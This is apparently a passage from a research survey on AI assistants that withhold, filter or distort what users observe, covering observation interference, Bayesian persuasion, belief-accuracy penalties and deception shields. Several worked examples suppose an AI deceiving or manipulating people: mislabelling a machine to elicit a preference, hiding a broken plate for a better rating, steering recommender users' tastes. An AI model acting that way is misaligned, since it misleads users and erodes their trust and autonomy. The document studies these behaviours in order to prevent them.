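The idea comes from the statistician David Blackwell, whose *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if a statistician could use it to achieve any pattern of expected losses that the other allowed. He proved that an experiment is always at least as informative as a garbled version of it, and that the converse holds when there are two possible states. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a proof that didn't require a finite number of outcomes. *The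 Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the general result that one signal is a garbling of another exactly when no Bayesian would prefer it, whatever her prior beliefs and goals.

Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. For example, a camera pointed at the cupboards and one pointed at the floor each show something the other doesn't.

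Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative observation. They require equal effects because an assistant often has to choose between informing someone and getting the work done, and they didn't want to count every such choice as interference.

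### Filtering a list

In the main example, a user asks her computer which versions of CUDA she can install. Of the ten versions, some are available, and some of those are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows which are compatible, but it can only remove versions from the list. The user then installs a version from the list, and she and the assistant each get a payoff of 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

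The best assistant removes every incompatible version. Suppose only one of four versions is compatible. The user picks the right one a quarter of the time from the full list, and always from the filtered list. She doesn't have to know about the filter, because anything left on the list works.

Removing a version is observation-interfering, since she could have crossed it off a full list herself. Yet every optimal policy pair in this game requires the assistant to do it, because the assistant has private information it can't pass on any other way. If it could send her a message, it would lose this incentive, since it could show all the versions and say which ones work. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal pair without interference always exists when the assistant has a free message channel with enough capacity. They still expect interference to matter for assistants that can write to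 their users, because real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

### Why more information can seem to hurt

The filtered list looks like an exception to the rule that free information can't hurt a lone decision maker on average if her model is correct. An intuitive reason for the rule is that she can always ignore the information and act as she would have without it. I. J. Good published a well-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

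Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999) point out in *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information* that more information can leave people worse off when they have different aims and respond to each other. When two players share a goal, giving either of them more informative observations never lowers the best return they can achieve together. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* for a human and an assistant that can act, switch itself off or wait for the human's decision.

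The filter is consistent with this because its removals depend on what the assistant knows. If the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the filtered list, but not from the full one, which versions are compatible. However, she can't tell whether a missing version is unavailable or just incompatible. She can't reconstruct either list from the other, so the filtered list isn't a garbling of the full one.

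Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares whole policies instead of single actions. A policy interferes if another policy would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate rewards but give the human a more informative signal, assuming she knows which policy the assistant follows. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this sense.

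The main step of the proof reuses the "ignore it" argument. Suppose an optimal pair includes a policy that interferes. If the more informative policy replaces it, the human can garble her own observations until they match what she would have seen before. She then acts as before, so the return is the same. But there might be an endless series of policies, each more informative than the last. To rule this out, the proof uses an optimal policy that leaves her with the least uncertainty about the state, measured by entropy, and shows that no policy can be more informative.

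A non-interfering policy can still change every observation the user gets. For example, suppose a thermometer shows a random number between −20 and 0 if it is cold, and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. An assistant with better information could replace each reading with its own estimate of the temperature. The original readings are lost, but a user who knows the policy learns more about the weather.

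The theorem guarantees only that a suitable pair exists. The human's part of the pair may be something no real person would do, and the other two incentives arise because people don't always follow that part.

### A false choice that reveals a preference

Suppose a user is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster, one with an AMD chip and the other with an Intel chip. Both are designed for ordinary processors (CPUs). She cares a little about the brand, but much more about whether a machine is designed for CPUs or graphics processors (GPUs). The assistant doesn't know which type she prefers, and it will later have to choose between the two types for her.

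If she sees the true descriptions, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about which type of machine she prefers for the later job. If it instead makes one of the machines look like a GPU machine, it can learn this from her choice, and she loses at most 1 on the first job. The right type of machine is worth 10 on the later job and the wrong type is worth nothing, so if both preferences are equally likely, she gains 5 on average when the assistant knows her preference instead of guessing.

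She could reveal her preference without interference by using a code, such as picking the first machine if she likes GPUs and the second if she likes CPUs. That pair of policies is also optimal, but it requires her to give up her favourite brand to follow a convention nobody has told her about. Emmons and colleagues assume that people normally pick what they like best when they know of no later consequences. Under that assumption, every optimal pair in this game involves interference.

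Letting the assistant talk to her doesn't remove this incentive, because the assistant needs information from her, so she has to be able to answer. If both can communicate freely, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which she behaves naturally and the assistant hides nothing. The incentive also disappears if her ordinary actions reveal her preference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if she and the assistant can independently work out which action goes with which goal, the assistant becomes certain of her goal after a single step.

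This is the least comfortable of the three examples, since the user may end up falsely believing that her job is running on a GPU machine. One objection is that the assistant should simply ask her. Emmons and colleagues reply that it may have many decisions to make and that constant questions would be a burden. That is reasonable for many small preferences, but in this example one question would settle the matter, and it would be less of a burden than running a job on a machine the user didn't choose.

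### Short instructions for a person who makes mistakes

The third incentive does not require either side to have private information. Suppose a user has to run a command with one of two options. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the value of each option, or a short summary, which identifies only the better one. The summary is a garbling of the manual.

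A user who always picked the better option would do equally well with both. Suppose instead that she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, so that her mistakes depend on how much is at stake. With the manual, her expected return is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 7 \cdot \frac{e^7}{e^7+1} + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot \frac{e^1}{e^1+1} \approx 3.86$$

With the summary, the better option is worth 4 on average, so she gets

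$$4 \cdot \frac{e^4}{e^4+1} \approx 3.93$$

When she reads in the manual that the difference is only 1, she picks the worse option 27% of the time, compared with less than 2% when she reads the summary. The assistant therefore shows her the summary, much as the kitchen robot closed a cupboard so that its owner wouldn't eat expired food.

A message channel doesn't help, because she already has access to everything the assistant could say. The incentive fades as she becomes more reliable, and it reverses if she is unreliable enough. With $\beta = 0.1$, she gets about 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, because learning that 7 is at stake makes her noticeably more careful.

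Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual. That is plausible, but in the calculation the user understands the manual perfectly and still picks the worse option because the difference is small. A real person who has read that option 1 is slightly better would probably use option 1. The example shows that the incentive can exist, but it is little evidence of how long instructions affect people. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the more general point that people may misinterpret an AI's signal or give it the wrong weight, so the signal can be worth less to them in practice than if they used it optimally.

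### How much to hide

When an assistant hides things to pass on private information, it also destroys information the person could have used. Emmons and colleagues studied this trade-off by simulating a game with five products. Each product has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product. The assistant sees the second quality, but only for some products, and it can hide products from the human. Its best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest values for the second quality, counting any value it can't see as 0.5. The human then picks from the remaining products based on the first quality, with Boltzmann noise.

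When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which meant making the choice for her. When she chose more reliably, hiding too many did more harm than good. An assistant with no private observations did best by hiding nothing, and the more private observations it had, the more hiding helped.

At the extremes, the average payoffs follow exactly from the rules of the game:

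| | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She picks at random; assistant sees 2 products | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| She picks the best she sees; assistant sees none | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| She picks the best she sees; assistant sees 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| She picks the best she sees; assistant sees all 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

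A careful person gains little when an assistant hides products from her. An assistant that sees two products can make her less than 2% better off by hiding one, and it makes her worse off if it hides three. It would help her more if it could tell her what it knew. The simulation contains no real people, and the simulated human never infers anything from a product's absence.

### Knowing the assistant's policy

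Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game can form calibrated beliefs about the state of the world despite interference. If her beliefs are calibrated, the things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. She treats the assistant as part of the environment and applies Bayes' rule, as in an ordinary POMDP. Interference can make her less certain, but it doesn't make her probabilities wrong, which is why Emmons and colleagues don't call it deception.

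Suppose the household robot moves the plates on 20% of evenings, and the owner checks a kitchen camera from work. On half of all evenings, chosen at random, the robot covers the camera. If she knows this, she is 20% sure that the plates have moved when the camera is covered, which is the correct probability. Now suppose the robot covers the camera only when it moves the plates. If she knows that, she learns as much from a covered camera as she would from a clear view. But if she still thinks the robot covers it at random, she remains only 20% sure when the camera is covered, even though the plates have moved on every such evening.

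Emmons and colleagues give two ways to relax the requirement that she know the policy. If the policy changes between rounds, she can track it if she knows the starting policy and the rule for changing it. If she is unsure of the policy, she can assign a probability to each policy she considers possible, and her beliefs will still be calibrated if those probabilities are.

Even this is a lot to ask of someone using a commercial assistant, since the developer may change the assistant's policy without telling her. Biswas and colleagues found that participants often badly misjudged how accurate an AI was, which is a much simpler fact.

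Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand usually reasoned only one or two steps about a partner. In their game, a person who reasons one step ignores what she could learn from the assistant's decision to consult her. For her, the rule about information fails again, because giving her more information can lower the return even though the assistant shares her goals. The assistant may therefore have a reason to give her less.

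*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods that let a human and an assistant learn to cooperate almost optimally over repeated rounds. The human changes her behaviour rarely and the assistant adapts to her. But the guarantee holds only if both follow the prescribed methods, so it doesn't cover a user who learns in her own way. For large problems, optimal play is probably out of reach anyway, because finding an optimal pair of strategies is NEXP-hard, which is harder than PSPACE-complete. This difficulty is another reason to let the human and assistant talk, because if they share all their information, the problem reduces to an ordinary POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete.

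### An honest prosecutor with a different goal

Calibrated beliefs don't protect a person from an informant whose goals differ from theirs. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses which tests to run and which questions to ask, but must by law report the results truthfully.

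If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he finds out everything, she convicts 30% of defendants. His best investigation lies between the two. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and it does so for 3/7 of innocent defendants as well. Out of 100 defendants, it clears 40, all of them innocent. It points to the guilt of 60, of whom 30 are guilty. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, so when it points to guilt she correctly concludes that

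$$\Pr(\text{guilty} \mid \text{points to guilt}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac37} = 0.5$$

At 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

The judge's beliefs are correct on average, because $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction Bayes' rule places on a sender, who can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the starting one. The investigation doesn't help the judge, who reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. With the full facts, she would have decided every case correctly.

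The result assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation before he knows how it will turn out, and that the judge knows which one he chose. It still holds if he can conceal some findings, as long as she can verify what he does report. A chatbot that can invent facts doesn't satisfy these conditions, but a sender who doesn't satisfy them gains no more from communicating than the prosecutor does.

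The amount a sender reveals is also an unreliable guide to how closely his interests match the receiver's. If the judge were willing to convict at a 40% probability of guilt, her behaviour would be closer to what the prosecutor wants, and he would tell her less. He could let the investigation point to guilt for 64% of innocent defendants, and she would convict 75% of the time. In another example, a lobbyist funds a study to influence a politician. His preferred policy depends partly on what is best for society, with weight $\alpha$, and partly on a fixed target of his own. He reveals everything if $\alpha$ is above one half and nothing if it is below, however extreme his target is.

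### What a ban would cost

The filtered list and the prosecutor's investigation both give a person only some of the available facts, and in both cases the person can still have calibrated beliefs. But the filter helps the user install a version that works, while the prosecutor's selection helps the judge decide no better than if the prosecutor had said nothing. So evidence that an assistant withheld something is not enough to show that its goals differ from the user's. A tester would also have to compare how well the user does, by the user's own standards, with and without the missing information.

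A flat ban on withholding information would stop the prosecutor, but it would also rule out the filter. Taken literally, it would even forbid summaries, since any summary of a web page is a garbling of the page. A ban that applied only to whole policies would have no downside if people played optimally, but it would still forbid the short instructions that help users who are prone to mistakes.

Full disclosure can also help a person less than partial disclosure when others hear the same advice. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI whose advice reaches both an attacker and a defender. In one game, the defender's expected payoff is 1/2 if the AI reveals everything or nothing, but 3/4 if it reveals only part of what it knows.

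These arguments for withholding assume that the assistant shares the user's goals exactly and is right about the facts. If it wrongly thinks a version of CUDA is incompatible, it hides a version she could have used, and she has no way to notice. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. The assistant could add the line "three incompatible versions hidden" to the list, with a button to show them, which would keep most of the benefit and tell her the assistant's policy.

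## Writing beliefs into the agent's objective

A button that reveals the hidden versions of CUDA helps a user only if she presses it. A designer can instead put the user's beliefs into the agent's objective, so that the agent scores lower if it leaves her misinformed, whether or not she checks. The augmented reward of Klassen and colleagues does this only indirectly, through the harm a false belief later causes the person, and they acknowledge that it gives no direct way to penalise the belief itself.

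### Penalties on the belief state

A direct penalty needs a number for how bad a belief state is. One option is to measure how wrong the owner is. If she gives the true state $s^*$ a probability of $b(s^*)$, her inaccuracy is

$$-\ln b(s^*)$$

This is zero when she is certain of the truth, and it grows without limit as her probability for the truth approaches zero. Another option is to measure how much her beliefs have changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between her new belief state $b'$ and her old one $b$:

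$$D(b' \,\|\, b) = \sum_s b'(s)\,\ln\frac{b'(s)}{b(s)}$$

Suppose the plates can only be in the right-hand cupboard or the corner one. They start in the right-hand cupboard, and the owner is 95% sure they are there.

| | Her probability for the true place | Inaccuracy penalty | Change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves the plates on the right | 95% | 0.05 | 0 |
| It moves them and says nothing | 5% | 3.0 | 0 |
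| It moves them and leaves a note that she believes | 99% | 0.01 | 2.9 |

The change penalty favours the wrong action in this case. The robot receives no penalty for silence and a penalty of 2.9 for honesty, so it would even have a reason to remove a note that somebody else had left. The inaccuracy penalty works much better. Suppose one unit of inaccuracy counts as much as one step, writing a note takes one step and putting the plates back takes four. The total penalty is then 3.0 for silence, 4.05 for putting the plates back and 1.01 for writing the note, so the robot writes the note.

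The same penalty also gives the robot a reason to keep writing. Suppose there are 20 jars on the shelf and the owner has no idea whether each is more than half full. The penalty for her ignorance is 0.69 per jar, or about 14 in total, which is more than four times the penalty for the plates. If the robot could describe the jars with little effort, it would do so even if she didn't need to know. It would also tell her what was in her lodger's medical letters, because that would make her beliefs about the lodger more accurate. The designer could limit the penalty to facts that the owner needs, but the robot would then have to know which facts those are.

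The robot can also reduce inaccuracy by changing the world to match a false belief. If the owner is 95% sure that the milk has run out, but there is a bottle behind the juice, her inaccuracy is 3.0. Telling her about the bottle reduces it to 0.01, and pouring the milk away reduces it to 0.05. If pouring takes slightly less effort than writing a note, the robot pours the milk away. Putting the plates back where she expects them is a harmless example of the same method. Even a false rumour would cut the penalty from 3.0 to 0.69 if it left her unsure whether there was any milk.

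To compute either penalty, the robot must infer her probabilities from what she does and says, and mistakes in that inference cause errors in its reward. If it wrongly assumes that she reads every note, it will record a penalty of 0.01 for an evening that ended with her 95% sure of the wrong cupboard.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares measures of deception in simulated conversations. In one conversation, a seller who wants a buyer to view a small house describes it as "quite spacious". Deceptive regret averages how far each message moves the listener's beliefs, whether towards the truth or away from it. Belief misalignment, which the paper introduces, measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth, and it agreed with people's judgements of deception better than any other measure tested.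 The researchers also used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to discourage deception, and report 77.6% less of it than in other instruction-tuned models.

A language model played the listener in these conversations, with no instruction to be suspicious, and a language model also estimated what the listener believed. The result shows that training against deception can change what a model says, but not that real house buyers would end up better informed.

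### What to compare her beliefs with

If a buyer arrives with a false belief and leaves with it, an objective that scores her final accuracy can penalize the seller for a mistake he didn't cause. A designer needs a baseline to separate the agent's contribution from everything else. The baseline could be the person's starting beliefs or the beliefs she would have had if the agent had done nothing.

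Suppose the owner's sister moves the plates while the robot is busy at the oven. If the baseline is the starting state, the owner's inaccuracy has risen from 0.05 to 3.0, so the robot has to correct her belief or take the penalty. The robot can stay silent without penalty under an inaction baseline, because the sister would have moved the plates anyway. A third baseline accounts for how the owner's beliefs would naturally have changed over time. She would have discovered the move at dinner, so the robot would be penalised only if it delayed that discovery.

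Inaction is a strange baseline for a useful machine. If the robot hadn't cooked, the owner would have cooked for herself and seen where everything was, so compared with inaction, every meal the robot makes leaves her knowing less about her kitchen. That may be a loss, and Klassen and colleagues mention a related worry that people's know-how will erode as they delegate more to machines. But a heavy penalty for that loss would stop the robot from ever cooking.

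The main experiments with these baselines concern users' preferences in systems that recommend content. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to see more of, so a belief about future content drives the change in taste. A system rewarded for long-term engagement can exploit this by moving users towards tastes that make their choices more predictable.

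The researchers used two baselines. One was the user's initial tastes. The other was the tastes she would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would have used someone with access to all the content and the ability to process it, but nobody can collect data from such a person. Their system maximised a sum of three terms:

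$$R_{\text{now}} + w_1 R_{\text{start}} + w_2 R_{\text{natural}}$$

Each term scores the items that users chose. The first uses their current tastes, the second their initial tastes, and the third the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much the second and third terms count. The table shows the results with equal weights when the system trained directly on the simulated users.

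| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Rewarded for engagement alone | With the baseline terms |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The improvement in the lower two rows is expected, since training rewarded the second system for raising them. The accompanying 30% drop in engagement is more interesting. The researchers call it slight, though a company might disagree.

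In practice, a developer would have to predict how users' tastes change. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to do this from past recommendations and choices. Its predictions ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the total score of one rewarded for engagement alone, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. The method also requires a model of how people choose between items given their tastes, though it still predicted well when the researchers used a somewhat wrong model. They didn't test it on real users, whose tastes nobody can observe directly.

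Random recommendations would be a questionable baseline for beliefs. Someone who read random posts about vaccines would pick up the errors common in them, and a recommender that left her equally misinformed would count as harmless.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies baselines more broadly. It describes a person by her cognitive state, which includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences. An agent influences her if her cognitive state develops differently than it would have with an inactive agent. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, the total is positive after three theories.

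One possible remedy is to have a different version of Bob do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a problem with each.

| Who judges the agent's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Her early views become locked in, even if she would have outgrown them |
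| The person she would have become without the agent | The agent has no reason to help her do better than that |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
| The person now, ignoring the future | The agent may use clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose that version |
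| Every possible version, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

The last objective is the most cautious, but it suits preferences better than beliefs. If cognitive states include false beliefs, a person's deluded self can block any correction. Bob the conspiracy theorist wants to keep seeing conspiracy theories, so an assistant that talked him out of them would violate the objective, however good its evidence.

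### Removing the motive

Some researchers avoid scoring beliefs and try to make sure that the agent gains nothing by changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by marking part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent then scores each action $a$ by the return it would bring if the delicate part, $Z$, developed as it would have under some default action $\bar a$:

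$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the return and $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. The comparison excludes any benefit the agent gets through $Z$.

Suppose a robot breaks a plate, and its reward is the owner's rating of the evening. She gives 5 if she thinks nothing broke and 2 if she knows something did. Hiding the pieces subtracts 1 from the reward, so an ordinary robot hides them and gets 4 instead of 2. With a path-specific objective, the designer marks her belief as delicate and makes leaving the pieces on the floor the default. The robot then calculates its reward as if she will know about the plate whatever it does. Hiding the pieces would give it 1 and leaving them gives it 2, so it leaves them.

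The same robot would still move the other plates to the corner cupboard without leaving a note. Leaving one takes an extra step, and the objective doesn't include any benefit from informing her. The move doesn't change her belief, only whether it is true, so there is no influence to remove. Epistemic side effects of this kind can occur without any motive to influence beliefs, so a method that only removes such motives can't prevent them.

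Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do it much harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear arguments from many directions. Beliefs about where things are in a kitchen are much easier to upset.

In the first test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the shorter path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the longer path for a reward of 1, but if it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the shorter path. The researchers consider this flexibility sensible, but it is less attractive when the delicate state is a belief. A sales agent that had accidentally convinced a customer that an optional fee was compulsory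 could then collect the fee.

The second test used a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The method needs a forecast of how the delicate part would develop by default. Over more than one time step, a developer can't determine the effects the method relies on from experiments alone, and also needs a simulator or further assumptions.

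Cutting off all influence on a person also stops an agent from teaching or persuading her. A narrower approach forbids only deception, but it requires a definition of deception that a program can check. Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues proposed one based on causal models of games, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies it. Under this definition, a speaker deceives a listener about a claim if the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener falsely believes the claim, and the speaker doesn't believe it.

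The definition depends only on behaviour. A listener believes a claim if she acts as though she had observed that it was true and would have acted differently had she observed that it was false. A speaker intends an outcome if the speaker would have been content to do something else had that outcome been certain anyway. In one of the games, a defender is usually strong but sometimes weak, and an enemy attacks only those who retreat. Avoiding an attack is worth 2 to the defender, and retreating is worth 1 to a weak defender. A weak defender stands firm to avoid an attack. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat and get 3, so it intends to prevent the attack by standing firm. The enemy also wrongly believes that the defender is strong, so the defender has deceived the enemy without saying anything.

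By this definition, a robot that moves the plates to save steps isn't deceiving anyone. It would move them even if the owner were certain to open the right-hand cupboard, so it doesn't intend her choice. A ban on deception would stop the robot from hiding the broken plate to get a better rating, but it wouldn't stop the robot from moving the plates to save steps.

Sahbane and colleagues enforced the ban with a shield, a program that checks each new policy for deception and accepts it only if it passes. They compared the shield with a path-specific objective, and both methods produced an honest defender. In the other game, the speaker knows a number that the listener has to guess, and the speaker earns nothing unless it influences the guess. The path-specific agent learned nothing useful, while the shielded one learned to report the number truthfully. Both games last a single round and are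 small enough for the shield to check every situation. The shield also needs a safe policy to start from and a correct model of how the listener will respond, including how she would act if she knew the truth.

The most ambitious proposal for removing the motive comes from the research organisation LawZero and its collaborators. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train a system that estimates the probability of statements and has no stake in what people do with the answers. They call its training consequence-invariant, meaning that the training objective depends only on a fixed set of data and the system's starting assumptions, and never on what happens after an answer reaches anyone. Developers can't choose between two versions by checking which made fewer errors in use, since that could favour a system that steers the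 world towards its own predictions. Any observed effects of its answers can enter the data for a later version only as ordinary facts.

The data also have to distinguish "someone claimed that the vaccine is dangerous" from "the vaccine is dangerous". The system is meant to explain why people say things, rather than imitate people or tell them what they want to hear. It should still be able to predict how its own answers will affect people, as it predicts anything else.

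Bengio and colleagues argue that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and summarise the argument in a bound:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the share a thousandfold, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million. The inequality holds under its assumptions, but the argument that both quantities are small rests only on plausibility. The paper sets requirements for labelling the data but gives no algorithm that meets them.

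The bound covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, such as a long series of false assurances that a plan is safe. It does not cover honest mistakes, so a predictor that told one owner the wrong cupboard would not count as dangerous. Training a predictor this way requires no model of the individual user. But a separate safety check has to estimate the harm an answer might do before releasing it, which again requires predicting how people will react.

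When a prediction can make itself true, accuracy doesn't determine what to tell people. Suppose drivers stay calm if a system predicts a 10% chance of a petrol shortage, and the chance is then 10%. If it predicts 80%, they rush to fill their tanks and the chance becomes 80%. Since both predictions are accurate, Bengio's group leaves the choice to a separate layer of code with explicit rules that people can audit. This makes the influence visible, but somebody still has to write a rule about which belief the public should have.

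### Controlling beliefs and preferences together

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence people and try to set limits on how. They treat the world $x$, a person's preferences $\theta$ and her beliefs $b$ as one state that changes at every step:

$$(x, \theta, b) \;\xrightarrow{\ a,\ m\ }\; (x', \theta', b')$$

The primes mark the new state, which depends partly on chance. The system's action is $a$, and $m$ is the way it presents information, which designers control. Separating $a$ from $m$ lets an investigator ask whether a user's belief came from what the system chose to say or from how the information was presented, for example on a screen that shows only one answer at a time.

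The system tries to improve the person's well-being within several constraints. The one about beliefs, called epistemic integrity, requires that, for each factual belief that shapes her preferences, her expected error doesn't increase from one step to the next. If her belief about the plates qualifies, and inaccuracy is the measure of error, the robot may not let her error rise from 0.05 to 3.0. A note satisfies the constraint. Once her error is no higher than before, the robot has no further reason to describe the jars or report the lodger's letters, so a limit on error avoids the worst effects of a penalty.

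The rule has its own drawbacks. It always compares against the moment before, so if the sister moves the plates, the robot breaks the rule unless it tells the owner immediately. The rule also forbids worsening one belief to improve another. A physics teacher who compares an atom to a small solar system improves many of a pupil's beliefs but worsens a few, so a strict reading would rule out that lesson.

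Another constraint, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast the system may move a person's preferences away from a baseline. Kanwal and Tran say the baseline should depend on the setting. For a teaching system, it might be what a human tutor would have done. They also warn that no intervention is the wrong baseline when someone's existing course is harmful, as in addiction.

To apply both constraints, the system has to know whether it has changed a belief or a preference, and it can't tell from behaviour alone. If an assistant persuades someone to give up meat, it might have corrected a mistake about nutrition or changed what she cares about. Correcting the mistake would fit epistemic integrity, while changing her values would use up some of the influence allowance. A system that classified its own effects would have an incentive to record every success as a correction. Kanwal and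 Tran's paper is a sketch with no experiments and leaves open how to measure error, where to set the limits and which baseline to use.

### Which belief changes are bad

With all of these methods, someone has to decide which changes in belief to prevent, and measuring beliefs can't settle that. Suppose an office worker thinks there is £80 in the collection tin, but it is empty because a colleague has either spent the money on her birthday present or stolen it. Her belief is the same in both cases, so any penalty computed from her belief about the tin will be the same too. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their example with Bob, where the same influence can seem desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same.

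One view is that false beliefs are bad in themselves. Klassen and colleagues mention this as a reason to penalise them directly, and it would explain why it is wrong to leave the owner misinformed about her plates even on an evening when she eats out. It also implies that there is something bad about surprise parties and telling children about the tooth fairy. A defender of this view could reply that these falsehoods are small and short-lived, and that other benefits outweigh them. But then the agent needs to know about those benefits and can't judge its effects on beliefs by accuracy alone.

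Even people who agree that deception is wrong disagree about what it includes, and Abdulhai and colleagues describe a long argument about this among philosophers. The traditional definition, causing someone to believe something false, covers honest mistakes, so many philosophers also require intention. Some count omissions, such as allowing a person to keep a false belief. Requiring intention would excuse the robot's silent move, while counting omissions could oblige it to speak up even when the sister moved the plates.

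Others object to belief changes only when they harm the person. This view permits the party and the tooth fairy, and it explains why it was a mistake to tell someone that the mall was open during a pandemic without mentioning the danger. But it is hard to decide what counts as harm and over what period. For example, the news app in the Toronto group's 2022 paper hides bad news to avoid upsetting its reader. Hiding a flood warning would seem kind if the app measured her mood that evening, but terrible if it measured how she was doing the next week.

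Taking a longer view doesn't help when the news is about an earthquake on the other side of the world. The reader can do nothing about it, and she may well be happier not knowing. Many readers would still be angry to discover that an app had been choosing what they believed about the world. Their complaint would be about autonomy, a person's control over how she forms her views.

Autonomy is hard to turn into a rule because nobody forms beliefs without outside influence. Kanwal and Tran point to moral education and public health campaigns, which shape people deliberately and often with good reason. It also matters who does the shaping. Parents have some authority over what their young children believe, so an assistant can act on that authority when the parents ask it to play along with the tooth fairy. An app has no such authority over an adult reader.

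Consent can distinguish a service from censorship. If a reader has asked for no bad news after nine in the evening, an app that withholds it is doing her a service, even though she ends up with the same beliefs as a reader whose app withholds it without being asked. Consent is probably the most practical standard for a personal assistant, because the assistant can ask what its user wants to hear about.

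But people can't agree in advance to the details of a surprise party; at most, they can say that they like surprises. People also change their minds. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order some. Influence can even produce consent, as with Bob the conspiracy theorist, who approves of what the system did to him. One of Kanwal and Tran's constraints requires the person to endorse the outcome at the end. Bob would endorse it, so protecting him would take one of their other constraints, on factual error or on influence.

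Consent also has to come from the right person, which is difficult when people's interests conflict. Suppose the lodger is planning to move out and hasn't told the owner, who is 95% sure she will stay. The owner's inaccuracy is 3.0 and the lodger's is zero, since she knows her own plans. Telling the owner lowers the total, however little weight the designer gives the owner, as long as the robot also tells the lodger that it has done so. Otherwise the lodger would wrongly think the owner still didn't know. An inaccuracy penalty therefore favours disclosure, because the person keeping a secret already knows it. A penalty for harm would take the lodger's interests into account, but the designer would have to decide how to weigh her privacy against the owner's need to find a new tenant.

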